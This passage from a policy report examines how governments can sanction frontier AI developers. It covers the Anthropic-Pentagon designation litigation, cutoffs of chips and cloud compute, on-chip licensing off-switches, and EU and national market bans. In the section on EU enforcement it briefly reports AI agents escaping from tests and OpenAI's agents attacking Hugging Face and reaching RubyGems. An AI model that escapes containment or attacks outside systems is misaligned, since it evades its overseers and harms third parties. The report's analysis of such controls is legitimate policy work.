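The judges also reviewed different decisions. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, and the government could tie neither to a specific danger. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain. It could also consider a later exchange in which Anthropic had seen the Pentagon's reasons and answered them.

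The courts disagree about Hegseth's motive. The ultimatum of February 24 supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because Hegseth tied the designation to the contract term two days before Amodei publicly refused it. If Anthropic had signed, Hegseth would probably not have sanctioned it. Lin relied on the posts of February 27, which attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and on Michael's assessment, which counted its statements to the press as part of the risk. Anthropic's refusal of the term seems to have led to the sanction, but it doesn't explain why the ban covered agencies with no military role, or companies whose dealings with Anthropic had nothing to do with the Pentagon.

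They also disagreed about urgency. Lin saw none, since the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude. The 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removing the old version support her view. She also cited the D.C. Circuit's own August 18 ruling in a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai, which held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice before labeling it a "Chinese military company".

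On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with earlier decisions (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

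| Measure | What it prohibited | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency | Blocked since March 26; Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Hegseth's directive | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Blocked since March 26; Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's national security systems | Blocked since March 26; Lin set it aside |
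| Section 4713 designation | Anthropic's products in Pentagon purchases, including contractors' work on them | In force; rehearing request pending |

### What the exclusion cost

The government's own purchases were a small part of Anthropic's business. The full $200 million the Pentagon could spend under the 2025 agreement equaled about one day of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic stood to lose much more business from the contractors.

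The company told Lin that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It estimated the damage to its total 2026 revenue at "multiple billions of dollars". The company made these estimates for a lawsuit in which large losses helped its case, but the government offered no evidence against them.

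Such a loss would have been much more serious at the end of 2025 than in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) grew from about $9 billion to above $65 billion between those dates, so a loss of $3 billion would have been a third of revenue in 2025 but less than a twentieth by the summer of 2026.

If companies had strictly obeyed Hegseth's directive, Anthropic could have lost far more than that. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose marketplaces are Anthropic's main sales channels, all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. They also supply much of the compute that runs Claude. If the three had stopped "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, it would have lost those channels and many of its data centers at once. Anthropic apparently did not assume this in its estimate. The three companies would have had strong reasons to fight such an order,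 especially Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

Some customers reacted before any court could rule. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defense. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and had no clear guidance about products built partly with Claude.

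The government argued that Anthropic's growth in the spring showed that the designation had not really harmed its reputation. Lin gave this argument little weight, and she was right to do so for the wider ban. Her injunction stopped that ban after less than four weeks, too soon for most large companies to end a contract and move to another model. The growth came later, when customers could again deal with Anthropic freely outside Pentagon work, so it is almost no evidence of what a year of the full ban would have done.

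The growth is better evidence about the narrower sanction, because the section 4713 designation stayed in force the whole time. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and the summer, although its products were officially barred from new Pentagon work for much of that period. Revenue might have grown faster without the designation, but a developer with enough private demand can evidently lose the Pentagon as a customer and hardly slow down. A firm that sells mainly to the military would suffer far more.

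Even the narrower designation can lead contractors to stop using Anthropic's products for work the law still allows. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop the products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may use Claude for its civilian customers, but it must keep that work out of products for the Pentagon. If its engineers write code for both, banning Claude throughout the company may be simpler than tracking where that code ends up.

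### Still doing business

The government never stopped dealing with Anthropic. On March 2, Michael described the company as an unacceptable threat to national security. On March 4, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on its new Mythos model. Amodei met White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together on it. According to news reports that Lin cited, NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using the model around this time, and the White House budget office prepared rules for other agencies to follow.

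Lin took all this as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its software. A more charitable explanation is that an official could trust Mythos to look for flaws in the government's own networks and still not want a supplier with reservations about warfare inside a weapons system. But Hegseth did not make that distinction when he declared Anthropic's products a supply chain risk for the whole department.

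These dealings probably weakened the threat to Anthropic more than to its competitors. Officials went back to Anthropic because it had a model they wanted and could not easily get elsewhere. At the February meeting, Hegseth had told the company that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the two directives. A developer whose models are easier to replace could not count on friendly contact from officials the day after its designation.

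## Can a developer be stopped by cutting off its chips and cloud computing?

Anthropic kept growing after it lost the Pentagon as a customer, but no frontier developer could operate without compute. If a developer rents its compute, a government could stop it within days by cutting off its cloud service. Blocking sales of new chips to a developer would work much more slowly, and no government can yet disable the chips a developer already has.

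### Three ways to cut off compute

| | Refusing new chips | Ending cloud service | Disabling installed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Chip sellers, on a government's order | Every cloud company that serves the developer | Whoever holds the keys to locks built into the chips |
| When the developer feels it | After months, as rivals add chips | Within hours or days | When the chips' current permission runs out |
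| What it can still do | Train and run models on the chips it has | Run its models on chips it owns or can rent elsewhere | Run its models on chips without locks |
| Possible today | Yes, mainly against foreign firms | Yes, technically | No |

A developer that can't buy new chips loses no computing power at first, but it falls behind over time. Its existing chips will work for years, and it can move some of them from serving customers to training if it accepts the lost revenue. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computing power used for the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. If that pace continued, a developer that had matched its rivals could manage a training run only a quarter the size of their largest after one year, and a sixteenth after two. Better algorithms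 would still let it build more capable models on the same chips. The sanction is therefore more likely to make a firm less competitive than to stop it from building a dangerous model.

American export controls also work better against foreign developers than against American ones. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organizations that suppliers need a special license to deal with. A denial order can name an American company, but it covers items that leave the United States, so it would not clearly stop a developer from buying chips in Texas and using them there. The government would probably need a new law to prevent that, or an aggressive reading of an existing one, such as the Defense Production Act.

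Cloud companies are already technically able to cut off a customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 ways to control AI hardware and lists this as one of those available now. A provider can suspend the developer's account, give it fewer chips or refuse to run an unlicensed model. Providers regularly suspend customers who break their terms. In January 2021, Amazon suspended the social network Parler with little more than a day's notice, and Parler was offline for about five weeks. Parler needed only ordinary servers, whereas a frontier developer needs hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which few other companies could spare at short notice.

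The developer's weights might also be on the cloud company's servers when the order arrived, so the order would need to specify what happens to them. If the developer were allowed to copy the weights, it could take its models elsewhere. If not, it could lose access to its most valuable property as well as its compute.

A developer that one cloud provider rejects can go to another, perhaps in a country with looser rules, or split its work among several. Regulators would therefore need providers to check who their customers are and share that information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers and reports on their large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An order to cloud providers would also not affect chips that a developer owns, such as those in Google's data centers.

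No government is publicly known to have ordered cloud companies to cut off a frontier developer, although Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic could have had that effect. The best evidence of what happens when a technology company loses essential supplies comes from ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese makers of phones and network equipment.

### How ZTE stopped in 24 days

ZTE had already agreed in March 2017 to $1.19 billion in penalties for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea and lying to investigators. It also accepted a seven-year denial order, which the Commerce Department suspended but could activate if ZTE broke the agreement.

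The U.S. Department of Commerce activated the denial order against ZTE on April 15, 2018. ZTE had told officials that it was disciplining the employees responsible, but it had paid them full bonuses, according to the department's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018). ZTE (2018) called the order unfair. It said that it had discovered and reported the problem itself, had corrected it immediately, and had hired a law firm to investigate, but that the department did not wait for the investigation to finish. The department had said in its announcement that ZTE disclosed its false statements only after officials asked for proof of the discipline.

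The order barred ZTE from any transaction covered by US export rules and barred other companies from making such transactions with it. ZTE relied on American suppliers for important parts, including Qualcomm's processors and Lumentum's optical chips, and Fortune (2018) reported that it soon ran out of them. Twenty-four days after the order, on May 9, ZTE told investors in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that its major operating activities had ceased. It still had enough cash, but nobody could legally sell it the parts it needed.

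Four days later President Trump announced that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE "back into business, fast", and that he had told the Commerce Department to arrange it. The law firm Thompson Hine (2018) noted that he did this against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials. His intervention may have led other large companies to expect a rescue.

Under a settlement reached in June, ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow. It replaced its entire board and senior leadership, and agreed to let a compliance team chosen by the U.S. Department of Commerce monitor it for 10 years. The department lifted the order in July but had a new, suspended order in place that it could activate during those 10 years, according to its *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018).

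ZTE's revenue fell by more than 21% in 2018, to 85.5 billion yuan, and it lost 6.98 billion yuan (just over $1 billion). ZTE (2019) attributed the loss mainly to the penalty and the shutdown. The penalty was nearly as large as the loss, but ZTE had made a profit of about 4.6 billion yuan in 2017, so the shutdown probably also cost it about a year's profit. The damage did not last long. TelecomTV noted that the whole loss fell in the first half of the year, and ZTE expected to be profitable again in the first quarter of 2019.

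ZTE conceded much more under the order than it had under the fine. The company paid one of the largest export-control penalties in history, then misled the department again within months. The order cut off its supply of American parts, and after three months without them ZTE had accepted new leaders and a decade of monitoring.

### How Huawei adapted

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, citing its alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. Huawei was then the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment and its second-largest maker of phones. Unlike a denial order, an Entity List entry lets suppliers apply for licenses, although the department usually refuses them. The department also gave Huawei's suppliers repeated 90-day exemptions so that existing networks and phones would keep working.

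For the first year Huawei could still have its own processor designs made in Taiwan, because the rules did not cover most foreign-made chips. Its phones became hard to sell outside China sooner, because Google could no longer supply its apps for new models. In 2020 the department extended the rules to foreign chips made with American technology, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best processors, stopped shipping them that September. By then Huawei had had 16 months to stockpile chips. In November it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, partly so that Honor could buy chips again.

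Huawei's annual reports give these figures, in billions of yuan:

| Year | Total revenue | Consumer business, mainly phones |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | 349 |
| 2019 | 859 | 467 |
| 2020 | 891 | 483 |
| 2021 | 637 | 243 |
| 2022 | 642 | 215 |
| 2023 | 704 | 251 |
| 2024 | 862 | 339 |

Huawei's worst year came two years after the listing. Its consumer revenue fell by more than half between 2020 and 2022, partly because it sold Honor, while its network equipment sales held up. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China by the chipmaker SMIC, and its phone sales began to recover. By 2024 total revenue was within 4% of its 2020 peak, although consumer revenue was still 30% below its 2020 level.

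Huawei has also become China's main alternative to Nvidia in AI chips. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that its Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The claimed lead is partly due to US export controls, which have kept Nvidia's best products out of the country. HardverFokusz's *Huawei* (2026) reported that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand and planned to export few of them. Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, and its next model, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei makes up part of that gap by linking large numbers of chips, and it now has its own memory technology.

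Other Chinese suppliers are growing too. The memory maker CXMT took in 118.7 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times as much as a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). The article, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says export controls have sped up the move to domestic chips. CXMT's chief executive also cited higher prices during a worldwide memory shortage, so the controls explain only part of the growth.

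Huawei's new supply was not entirely Chinese. In 2024 researchers took apart one of its AI processors and found a part made by TSMC, which was not supposed to be supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the part for another customer, and it stopped shipping to that customer.

### Why only one of them nearly collapsed

The sanctions on ZTE took effect faster than those on Huawei. The denial order cut ZTE off from American parts in a day, before it could stockpile them. Huawei had 16 months before it lost its most important manufacturer, and licensed suppliers could sell it some less advanced parts even after that.

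Huawei also had far more resources than ZTE. Its 2018 revenue was more than eight times ZTE's, and it spent about 100 billion yuan on research that year, compared with ZTE's 10.9 billion. It had its own chip design division, HiSilicon, and could redesign products around the parts it could still get. It had enough money to survive several bad years while Chinese suppliers caught up.

ZTE also had little reason to spend years replacing American parts once it was clear that the US government would accept money, new managers and monitoring instead. Huawei never received a comparable offer. American officials distrusted its relationship with the Chinese government, which it could not easily change, so it had strong reason to invest in replacing its American suppliers.

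ZTE might also have adapted if its order had lasted for years, although it would first have had to survive with almost no sales. The two cases suggest that a sudden cutoff with achievable conditions can force a company to change its behavior, while a gradual cutoff without such conditions encourages it to find other suppliers. Having those suppliers would make the sanction less effective if a government wanted to use it again. Ansari notes that chip controls work because TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate advanced manufacturing, and that governments will lose leverage if this changes.

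An AI developer that could not buy new chips would be in a better position than either company. ZTE needed new parts for every product it sold, so it had to stop when they ran out. A developer can use the same chip to answer millions of requests. Losing cloud service would be closer to what happened to ZTE, because a developer that rents its compute has no chips of its own to keep using.

### Smuggled chips

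A developer that cannot buy chips legally may buy them on the black market. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's research center CSET, calls it indisputable that AI chips are reaching China and other unauthorized countries, but says nobody knows exactly how many. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarizes an NBC report. The Commerce Department announced in June that it had closed a possible loophole for exports through third countries.

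If most of that $2.5 billion was for servers that each hold eight leading chips and cost $300,000 to $400,000, it would buy roughly 50,000 to 67,000 chips. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, as an example of what a frontier developer uses. A single smuggling operation could therefore supply a sizable share of a frontier training cluster if the chips all went to one buyer.

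Smuggling works much better for a developer whose own government tolerates it. An American or European developer would have to hide tens of thousands of chips from its staff, its electricity supplier and its auditors, and its managers could go to prison. Black-market chips therefore limit the United States' power over a Chinese developer far more than they limit any government's power over a company on its own territory.

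Checking chips' locations is one way to detect smuggling. A server in a known place sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, and measurements from several servers narrow down its location. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the owner may have delayed it. CSET thinks such checks would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but that policymakers have given too little attention to their shortcomings. It recommends combining them with physical inspections.

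The Chip Security Act, which negotiators are considering for the annual US defense bill, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the act's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could verify chip locations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

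### Chips that need permission to run

Several researchers have proposed building an operating license into the chip, because knowing where a chip is does not stop anyone from using it. The license would be a cryptographic permission that expires unless an authority renews it, so the authority could revoke the license by refusing to renew it.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that an expiring license is the only reliable kind of remote off switch. A chip with such a license would stop when its permission expired, even if it were disconnected from the internet. An off switch that waited for a "stop" signal would be simpler, but the owner could block the signal by disconnecting the chip.

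The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It puts thousands of small security circuits on each chip, and each circuit works as follows:

1. The circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authority.
2. The authority signs the number with a secret key. The result is a license that works only for that number, so the owner cannot use it twice.
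3. The circuit checks the signature against a public key built permanently into the chip, then adds to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the circuit stops doing some essential task, such as routing data, and the chip's results become useless.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts of the chip that those circuits control. Petrie calculates that 10,000 circuits would take up only about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100.

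How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how long each license lasts. Petrie suggests licenses that last days, so that a network failure would not immediately shut down law-abiding users. Petrie and colleagues describe a different design, in which a separate processor inside a tamper-proof case controls the chip and might need an update every three months. A developer in good standing at the last renewal could then keep training for nearly three months after officials decided to stop it.

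This second design could also restrict particular activities. For example, a developer might need a license only for very large training runs and receive one after passing an audit. If it lost that license, it could still serve existing models to customers. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that a chip without a license could be limited to a basic set of safe uses instead of shutting down.

### Who would hold the keys

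A national regulator could issue the licenses, or several governments could share the power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central authority that would approve or deny each renewal based on current risks and on the chip owner's legal status and compliance with safety rules.

The number of signatures required would determine how easily a license could be revoked. If every government had to sign, any one of them could shut down a developer by refusing. If one signature were enough, a developer's home government could keep it running against the other governments' wishes. Requiring a majority would avoid both problems, but governments would have to agree on which of them belonged to the group.

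Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many countries will not accept chips that a foreign power can turn off. British and French politicians objected when the United States took one three-day-old AI model offline in June. A government with the only key to the world's AI chips could shut down far more, so other countries would have a strong reason to buy from Huawei instead.

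Anyone who stole the keys used to issue licenses could issue an unlimited number, and anyone who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key. The system would also have to be very reliable. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips with 1,000 circuits each need two licenses per circuit per day, or 2 billion a day.

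### How close the technology is

Parts of such a system already exist. Intel has sold server chips with features that customers unlock by buying a license, and Nvidia's H100 has built-in keys that can prove its identity. But Ansari found no working prototype of a secure off switch in April 2026. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If serious work had begun in April 2026, developers would have switched mostly to lockable chips by some point between late 2031 and 2034.

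Until then, a developer that lost its license could keep using older chips. Petrie has also proposed a version that would use security hardware already on current chips. It could be ready sooner, but a skilled attacker might defeat it by breaking a single component.

Congress has moved away from the idea of disabling chips. In 2025, Reuters reported that Foster planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export license. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act avoided mandatory kill switches, barred features that could disable a chip without due process, and left performance limits for a later study. A House committee's March 2026 version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require its security measures. Those measures would cover only chips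 that are exported or already abroad, not the ones American developers use at home.

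## Can other countries shut a developer out of their markets?

A government may protect its own leading AI company, but other governments have less reason to. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI had no office anywhere in the European Union, so the authority put no local OpenAI jobs at risk. Acting against a foreign developer still carries risks, because the country's own companies may rely on the product and the developer's home government may retaliate. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

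A foreign government can forbid a developer's sales on its territory, and it can tell app stores and internet providers to cut off the service. It usually can't seize the developer's servers or its models' weights.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers over providers of general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. They escalate in three steps:

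1. The Commission requests documents and information. It must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*.
2. It evaluates the model, with independent experts if it wishes. It can demand access to the model, including source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.
3. It asks the provider to meet its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

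In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products customers already have. The difference is small for a model that runs on the developer's servers.

*Article 93*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, sets out the third step. The Commission can demand measures against a risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. For a withdrawal, the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A recital in the act, reproduced by the unofficial legal site Springlex, also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's product safety rules. Under those rules, the authority must normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before acting, except in an emergency.

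The Commission may also open a "structured dialogue" before it asks for measures. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Most cases that get this far will probably end this way, since both sides avoid going to court.

The article uses the word "request", and the act's penalty for refusing is a fine, so Europe's strongest sanction ultimately depends on a weaker one. A developer that openly defied a recall would still struggle to keep European corporate customers, because their lawyers would advise against using its model.

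These powers began to apply on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that took effect six days earlier, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but did not weaken these powers. The official consolidated text marks no change to Article 93.

### How the Commission has used its powers so far

The Commission has not yet restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that more than 30 providers received one, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

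The Commission became more forceful as news spread that AI agents had escaped from tests. On September 11 its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's break-ins. It was still assessing their replies on December 6 and could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

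The slow start is partly due to staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. The Commission also depends on companies to report their own accidents. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software.

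Lawyers also disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. It exempts research, and its main concepts relate to products on the market. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties last from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that there is no consensus on how the powers apply to an unreleased model.

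Even if the Commission wins that argument, withdrawal is the wrong remedy for this danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, and a ban on sales to Europeans would not stop an agent in an American data center from reaching a European website. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the offending model and is now using a different one. The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained on a suspended model's outputs, but Article 93 refers only to "the model". Pandit suggested that regulators consider restricting a model's internet access until its developer solves the problem, which would address the risk more directly.

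### National blocks and what came of them

Individual countries have moved faster than the Commission, using privacy and internet laws that predate the AI Act.

| Country and service | Dates | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | March 31 to April 28, 2023 (4 weeks) | EU data protection law (GDPR), emergency order | OpenAI made changes and returned |
| Italy, DeepSeek | From January 30, 2025, with no end date | GDPR, emergency order | DeepSeek denied that EU law applied to it |
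| South Korea, new DeepSeek downloads | February 15 to April 28, 2025 (10 weeks) | Privacy law, on the regulator's recommendation | DeepSeek made changes and returned |
| Indonesia, Grok | January 10 to February 1, 2026 (3 weeks) | Rules for online services | Access returned, with conditions |
| Malaysia, Grok | January 11 to 23, 2026 (12 days) | Communications law | Access returned after new safeguards |

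Ten days after a software bug exposed some ChatGPT users' data, the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said the company had no legal basis for using such data in training, had not properly informed people, and did not check users' ages. The order did not require anyone to block the website, but OpenAI could hardly run a chatbot without processing what users typed, so it blocked Italian users itself.

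In April the authority published a list of conditions for lifting the order, with a deadline of April 30 for most of them. OpenAI met enough of them two days early. It published a fuller privacy notice, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The order succeeded quickly because OpenAI could comply easily, without retraining its models or removing Italians' data from them.

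Many Italians got around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, found a significant rise in Italians' use of tools for bypassing censorship after the ban. These workarounds made the block weak as a means of incapacitation, but they mattered less for deterrence, because OpenAI had stopped charging its Italian subscribers and lost that income whether or not they regained access.

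Italy had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When the authority asked what personal data the company collected, DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called this completely insufficient and issued the same kind of order it had used against OpenAI. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so Italian companies could legally run the model on their own computers without sending DeepSeek any data. The order therefore addressed the privacy problem, but it would not have helped if the model itself had been dangerous.

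South Korea's regulator persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app while it fixed its privacy practices. DeepSeek gave up little by agreeing, because people who already had the app could keep using it and anyone could still use the website. The regulator found that DeepSeek had been sending prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner, without users' consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, rewrote its privacy policy and returned to the app stores. It may have cooperated because the regulator offered it a clear way back, or because Italy had just closed its market to DeepSeek.

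In 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, within a day of each other, after users had prompted it to make sexualized images of real women and children. People in Malaysia could get past the block by using a VPN or changing a network setting. A few days after the blocks, X, the social network that hosts Grok, restricted the image feature. Regulators in Europe, Britain and California were also pressing the company, so the blocks were only part of the reason for the restriction.

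All five blocks concerned privacy or harmful images, and the fixes were modest. No country has yet excluded a developer to make it accept a major burden, such as delaying its best model.

### How large a market has to be

A developer that cares only about money will meet a country's demands if keeping the market is worth more than complying would cost. The more compliance costs, the larger the share of the developer's sales that country must account for.

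OpenAI earned little in Italy when the authority acted. The authority later fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI complained that this was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, a figure that implies revenue of about €800,000. OpenAI still made the changes within a month. The changes cost little, and the company had to worry that other European regulators would follow Italy's example. The EU's privacy regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT two weeks into the block.

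A frontier developer's sales by region are harder to find, but each region's share of world economic output gives a rough idea. The EU produces about 18% of world output and Britain about 3.4%. If Anthropic's $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 had been split in those proportions, about $3 billion would have come from the EU and a little under $600 million from Britain. At that rate, if half of revenue is left after the cost of serving customers, the EU would be worth about $6 billion a year to Anthropic and Britain about $1.2 billion.

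At those values, Anthropic would accept a safety requirement that cost $1 billion a year to stay in either market, but would accept one that cost $5 billion only to stay in the EU. If the requirement cost $10 billion, perhaps because it delayed releases worldwide, a market would need to supply nearly 30% of revenue to make compliance worthwhile. The two markets' estimated shares of revenue could be too low, because Anthropic doesn't sell in China, or too high, because Americans may buy more AI than the size of their economy suggests.

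Leaving a market may also cost a developer less than the sales it loses there. If it is short of compute, it can use the freed chips to serve customers elsewhere. Developers have also chosen to lose revenue. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

A developer can also change its product only for the country that complains, rather than worldwide, as OpenAI did with its age check for Italians. This makes compliance more likely, but means that one country's threat mainly protects people in that country.

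### Fear of losing the models

Small markets may also need the developer more than it needs them. Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made this argument on December 6, 2026, when he rejected calls for a law on frontier AI. He told the BBC that the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". He also opposed legally requiring tests before release (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*).

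Britain would need new legislation before it could threaten to shut a developer out of its market. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of power to restrict or halt a model's deployment among ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules. It also notes that companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. In October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece.

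Reynolds's fear has some basis. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a new model that could interpret images, citing unpredictable regulation. But developers have more often threatened to leave or delayed a launch than left. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, and took this back within days. Since the Commission gained its powers in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have answered its questions. By September 10 the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing both companies' advanced models, according to Cornelißen. The EU market is about five times the size of Britain's, though, so this record is only partly reassuring for Reynolds.

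Britain also risks losing access to American models without passing any law. In September 2026 the White House asked for an American review before Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic then restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The administration reversed its position in October after a British minister lobbied it. The June export order had also cut off British users of Fable 5, along with everyone else. Britain depended on the US government's goodwill in both cases, and holding back on regulation did not protect it.

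Reynolds was discussing a law that would apply to every frontier developer. Excluding one company is much less risky for the country that does it. If Britain shut out one developer for breaking a rule, British hospitals and companies could switch to a competitor, provided the others stayed. The excluded developer would lose customers who might never return. The threat is least credible against a company that is clearly ahead, because its models lack close substitutes.

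### Joining markets together

Several countries could make the threat together, so that a developer risked losing all their markets at once. The most developed plan comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify countries instead of companies. A country would qualify by adopting the standards in its own law and showing that it could enforce them. Members would then do two things:

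- ban imports of products whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries
- refuse to export specialized chips and other AI inputs to those countries

In one version, each country would license large models, the companies that train them and the data centers they use. A data center that rented compute to an unlicensed company could lose its own license. The suggested threshold for licensing a model is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

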